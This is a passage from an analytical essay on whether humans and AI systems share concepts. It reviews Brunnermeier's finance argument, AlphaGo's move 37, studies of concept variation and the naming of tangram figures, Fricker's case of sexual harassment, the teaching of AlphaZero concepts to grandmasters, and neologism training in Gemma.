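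An unreadable system doesn't necessarily create the asymmetry. If it behaves erratically, it doesn't understand anything either. If two trading systems can't read each other, neither understands the other. People can often do without an explanation if a system's past behaviour is reliable, as doctors did with aspirin. Brunnermeier is concerned about agents that adapt to what people do, so that the agents' past behaviour stops being a good guide.

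He applies this to market prices. Traders learn from a price because they know roughly how other people's information affects it, much as Ann works back from Ben's number to his evidence. If the price depends on AI agents whose rules nobody can interpret, traders can see the price but can't infer the information behind it, even though that information is still in the market.

Brunnermeier recommends preparing for this with measures such as keeping separate markets where people can trade without AI agents and giving central banks simpler rules. He calls his policy analysis speculative and says AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh the risks. He also lists advantages that people keep, such as local and private knowledge that never reaches the training data. His reasons make asymmetric understanding plausible, but he doesn't measure it and proposes doing so in future research.

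### What move 37 shows

His main example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its thirty-seventh move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. They saw its value only later, and the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

Brunnermeier argues that understanding was asymmetric when AlphaGo made the move. The program had valued the move correctly and the experts had misread it. This example fits his second condition better than his first, which requires AlphaGo to have understood how its human opponent would respond. The move is evidence that AlphaGo understood the board position, but not that it understood how its opponent would respond.

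He also says that the asymmetry disappeared once commentators understood the move's logic. This is hard to reconcile with his introduction, where he writes that the weaker party can't interpret the other's rule "even in principle". When he later explains his definition, he requires only that the rule remain impossible to explain in practice, which is the claim that move 37 supports.

"In principle" could mean that a person can't express the rule in the concepts she has now, or that she could never acquire concepts that would express it. If the commentators explained move 37 in terms they already had, it isn't an example of either. If they had to develop new concepts, they couldn't explain the move at first but learned to, much as Kuhn's historian does. Either way, move 37 isn't evidence of a concept that people could never acquire.

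But it doesn't show that people can close every such gap. Go was a favourable case, because both sides knew the board, the rules and what counted as winning. They differed only in the patterns they used to judge positions, and commentators could see from the rest of the game whether AlphaGo's judgement had been sound. A central bank that had misread a market might not get such a clear result. The commentators also learned only the logic of move 37, not the rule by which AlphaGo chose all its moves, so they could still have failed to predict its next surprising move.

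The example also shows that people can recognise skill they can't yet explain. The experts knew that AlphaGo played well because it won. Davidson's argument that we couldn't identify a language without being able to translate it doesn't rule this out, because AlphaGo wasn't using language. An agent could therefore give people good evidence that it had useful concepts before anyone could translate them.

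Length may be a more realistic obstacle than untranslatability. Brunnermeier, drawing on the mathematician Terence Tao, considers a proof that a computer has checked but no mathematician can absorb, even though each step could be in ordinary mathematical language. Similarly, anyone who knows arithmetic could follow any one of a neural network's calculations, but no one could follow them all and see why the network made its choice. In such cases, people need a translation short enough to learn. Researchers have looked for such translations in chess by trying to teach grandmasters concepts taken from a program that plays better than they do.

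## What happens in practice when a concept is missing?

Someone has to notice that a concept is missing before anyone can teach it. John and Marcus discovered that they meant different things by "oil" only because they disagreed about peak oil.

### Do people who share a word share a concept?

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested this with the names of ten animals and ten American politicians. They gave each of 1,799 people in the United States one name, such as "finch". Someone given "finch" was asked about every pair of the other nine animals, for example whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Participants answered all 36 questions twice and also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

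People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't choosing at random. For each word, the researchers then sorted people into groups with similar answers. Their statistical method adds a group only if this predicts the answers well enough to justify the extra complexity, given how often individuals contradict themselves. With samples of up to 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

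Marti and colleagues treated each group as having its own concept. To estimate how many concepts the whole population has, they borrowed a method ecologists use to work out how many species a survey missed. The highest estimate was about 50 concepts for a single word.

The number of concepts doesn't show how often two people will differ. If 83% of people share one concept and the rest are spread evenly over ten others, two people picked at random will match about 69% of the time. In the study, the chance of a match was between 14% and 70% for animals and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

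A second experiment used a different measure and found similar numbers of groups. Another 1,000 people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues point out that some of these people may have had the same idea of a seal but different ideas of "graceful".

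The participants were mostly unaware of the variation. They expected about two-thirds of other people to agree with them, and this estimate hardly changed whether actual agreement was close to zero or as high as 80%.

It is less clear how much this matters for Aumann's theorem, which only requires two people to assign probabilities to the same event. One person may think a finch is more like a whale than a penguin, and another may think the opposite, but they could still call exactly the same birds finches. "There is a finch in the garden" would then be the same event for both. Similarly, people with very different ideas of Abraham Lincoln all know which man the name refers to. The researchers didn't ask anyone to pick out the finches from a set of birds.

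Marti and colleagues also mention a 1973 study that comes closer to testing this. In it, the linguist William Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places, and disagree most about vessels with unusual shapes. Two people can see such a vessel clearly, yet one can be certain that it is a cup and the other certain that it isn't.

### How partners settle on a name

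People who know they have no shared term can create one. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, gave each of eight pairs of Stanford students two identical sets of 12 cards, one per partner. Each card showed an abstract black figure made from the pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. The partners sat on opposite sides of a screen and could talk freely. One, the director, had the cards in a particular order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers in the same order. They did this six times in about 25 minutes, with the same figures in a new order each time.

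Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and eight by the sixth. One director began by describing a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended by calling it "the ice skater". The number of times the director spoke about each figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The short names worked, since the matchers put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

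Directors also used fewer words towards the end of each round, possibly because fewer figures were left to choose from, and the last of the 12 needs no description. But this elimination helps equally in every round, so it can't explain why the sixth round took so many fewer words than the first. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that each pair was relying on descriptions that both had already accepted. On the first round, matchers asked for more detail about 36% of the figures. The simplest exchange, in which the director gives a description and the matcher accepts it at once, rose from 18% of cases to 84%.

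The listener's replies seem to matter. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a 1964 study by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back. In a 1989 study by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, people who listened to the whole conversation without taking part placed the figures less accurately than the matchers did.

The pattern is like the one in the orchard, where Ann uses 287 bits to explain the virus and then needs only one bit to say that a tree has it. But the students had less to explain, because both partners could see all the figures and already knew what an ice skater was. They had to agree on a name, but neither had to learn a concept from the other.

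### Thinking that you agree before you do

The students also found out after each round whether their cards matched. But in ordinary conversation, people often have to judge from a run of successful exchanges whether they mean the same thing. Liu, Tsang and Kelly (2026) used a computer simulation in *Forgetting Our Way to Shared Meaning* to study when this judgement is wrong.

In the simulation, two agents divide the same range of objects into categories. Each category has a *prototype*, or ideal example, and an agent puts an object in the category with the nearest prototype. Both agents see a random object and name its category. If they give different names, each agent moves its own prototype for the category the other named a little closer to the object.

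Suppose Ann and Ben rate weeks from 0 to 1 and call each one "bad" or "good". Ann's prototypes are at 0.2 and 0.6, so the boundary between her categories is at 0.4. Ben's are at 0.4 and 0.8, so his boundary is at 0.6. Ann calls a week rated 0.5 "good", and Ben calls it "bad". If each moves their prototype for the other's label 10% of the way towards 0.5, Ann's "bad" moves to 0.23 and Ben's "good" to 0.77. Their boundaries are now at 0.415 and 0.585, so the gap between them has narrowed from 0.2 to 0.17.

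Liu and colleagues compared agents that always move their prototypes by the same percentage with agents that move them by less and less over time. The agents that used a constant percentage ended up with closer prototypes and got there sooner. But the agents that moved their prototypes less over time were more likely to appear to agree early on, meaning that they gave matching names many times in a row.

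Ann and Ben can easily mistake a run of matches for a shared boundary. If their boundaries are 0.05 apart and all ratings are equally likely, they will disagree about one week in 20, but they still have a 36% chance of agreeing 20 weeks in a row. Agents that have almost stopped adjusting their boundaries can stay this far apart indefinitely, while those that keep adapting sometimes disagree because their boundaries are still shifting.

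The simulation had no human participants, and its settings make the size of the effect hard to interpret. At the mildest setting, the percentage by which agents move their prototypes shrinks by 0.001% of its value each round. After 500 rounds, the maximum, it would still be 99.5% of its starting value, so these agents should behave almost exactly like agents whose percentage stays fixed. Yet Liu and colleagues report almost no difference between this setting and one where the percentage shrinks a hundred times as fast.

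Both agents also start with the same number of categories in the same order. Ann and Ben may disagree about where "good" begins, but each already has a category for it. The model therefore covers misaligned concepts but not missing ones.

### Naming sexual harassment

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a case in which there was no established concept for what had happened. Carmita Wood worked in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University, where a senior professor repeatedly molested her. The stress made her ill, and she left the job. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she didn't know how to explain why she had left, so she gave personal reasons, and the office turned her down.

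In 1975, Wood met a group of women who discovered that they had all been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it but had no name for it. They considered terms such as "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", but settled on "sexual harassment" because they wanted a term that also covered subtler kinds of persistent behaviour.

Fricker argues that Wood could not fully understand her own experience because her society had no concept for it. The professor lacked the concept too, but only Wood suffered from its absence. Fricker calls this *hermeneutical injustice*, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts puts some people at an unfair disadvantage in understanding or explaining their lives.

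The philosopher Rebecca Mason replied in 2011 that Fricker had confused what Wood understood with what the public understood. Wood knew that the professor was mistreating her, looked for help and protested. On this view, women like Wood often understood their experiences well and could discuss them with one another, but they lacked a term that employers and officials would recognise. Gaile Pohlhaus added in 2012 that powerful people may refuse to learn such terms even when others offer them.

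It is hard to settle this from the historical record, because nobody measured what Wood understood before she met the group. Both accounts could be partly right, since she may have known that she had been wronged without knowing that her experience was part of a pattern. Each woman knew only her own case, much as Ben had separate surveys of leaves and fruit. They saw what the cases had in common when they compared them.

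Mason's reply is more convincing when applied to the benefits office. An official who had never heard of sexual harassment could still have understood a description of what the professor did, so the concept could be translated into ordinary language. But Wood would have had to describe a painful experience to a stranger on a form. Once the term was widely known, someone in her position could just write "sexual harassment".

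### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

In the harassment case, nobody tested people before and after they learned the concept. Researchers have done this in chess, using AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts accurately from the activity inside its network.

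In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players don't have. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered, then looked for a simple direction along which the network's activity was consistently higher for the preferred line.

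This produced many candidate directions, which the researchers filtered in two ways. They first discarded those whose concepts they could not teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the full program in positions illustrating the concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the directions that they could reconstruct better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

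Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

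| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.12 for this average, but that looks too small. If eight concepts gained at least one whole puzzle each and two lost at least one, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

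In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to advance a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence around the opponent's king, so in one continuation AlphaZero could give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. The grandmaster found none of the four solutions for this concept before the training and two of four after it.

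Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing a queen, but the way AlphaZero combined such ideas surprised the grandmaster. The researchers wrote their own description of the concept and admit that it may be incomplete.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a case where the teaching seems to have failed. The concept involved gaining space on the board while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but in a later puzzle rejected the right pawn move because the opponent could keep the extra material with a rook move. AlphaZero judged that the rook would be badly placed there.

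The grandmasters may have just become better at guessing what AlphaZero would play, without learning the concepts. The program often makes moves that break the usual rules of good chess, so after seeing a dozen of its solutions, a player might look harder for strange moves in every position. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players this strong look for such moves anyway. The new puzzles might also have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random. But the scores may understate what some players learned. In the 2023 version, the researchers report that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose another.

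The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. If such a group had improved just as much on the final puzzles, the gain would have had nothing to do with the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues made this comparison only with weaker versions of AlphaZero. Versions trained on a concept's positions did much better on new positions of the same kind than versions trained on random positions. But the concept-trained versions also did better on random positions, so the examples seem to have taught them some general skill as well.

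Testing players on a mixture of positions would also help show whether they can tell where a concept applies. The study shows that a few examples can bring the strongest human players closer to AlphaZero's choices, but it can't separate learning a concept from a general change in how they look for moves. The setting is also unusually favourable, because grandmasters and AlphaZero play the same game with the same goal, and the players already have many concepts from which to build new ones.

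### New words for language models

A person can also try to give a concept to an AI system. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma, a small language model made by Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The researchers gave each new word an embedding and trained only those numbers.

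To teach a word for single-sentence answers, for instance, they took 700 questions and added a request for that kind of answer to each. They paired these requests with suitable answers and adjusted the word's embedding until the word made such answers likely. They did the same for six other concepts, then tested the words on 100 new questions.

They also asked Gemma what each new word meant. In one version, it listed synonyms. In another, it answered a questionnaire about the word, and a larger Google model, Gemini, turned the answers into a description. The researchers then replaced the new word with the synonym or description and checked whether Gemma behaved the same way. The table shows how far each method moved Gemma from its usual behaviour (0%) towards that of the training examples (100%).

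| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Flattering answers | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma may already have had the concepts behind the new words, even though the words clearly work. The rest of the model stayed the same, so a new word could only call up behaviour Gemma could already produce. Most of the descriptions had nearly the same effect as the words, so ordinary English could express much of what the words did. Gemma's position is close to Ben's when he knows which nursery each tree came from. He already has a variable that matches the virus, and a few labelled trees are enough to show him which variable it is.

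A concept with no everyday name is a better candidate for a missing concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such an answer 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the word's training used many more than five examples. For short answers, the five examples worked better than the new word, 92% to 74%.

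Some of Gemma's descriptions of its new words make sense to a human reader. For example, its description of the word for wrong answers was that it produced answers showing a complete lack of understanding of the prompt. But the descriptions may not be a reliable way for people to learn a model's concepts, because Gemini may have contributed to the final versions based on patterns in Gemma's writing. The researchers suspect that this happened with a word that made Gemma use "like" more often.

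Other explanations work on the models but make no sense to people. In an early trial, researchers trained Gemma on a new word for single-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini's replies from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had trained Gemini on the new word. Google made both models, so similar training may explain why they respond alike.

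By the researchers' measure, "lack" is a fairly good translation, since it takes Gemma about 65% of the way to single-sentence answers. But someone who read it in a list of synonyms would be unlikely to guess that it meant "brief". The test measures whether an explanation has the right effect on a model, and a person could understand the same explanation differently or not at all. The study had no human learners, so it didn't test whether people could learn the concept, which would have required showing them the explanations and asking them to predict Gemma's answers.
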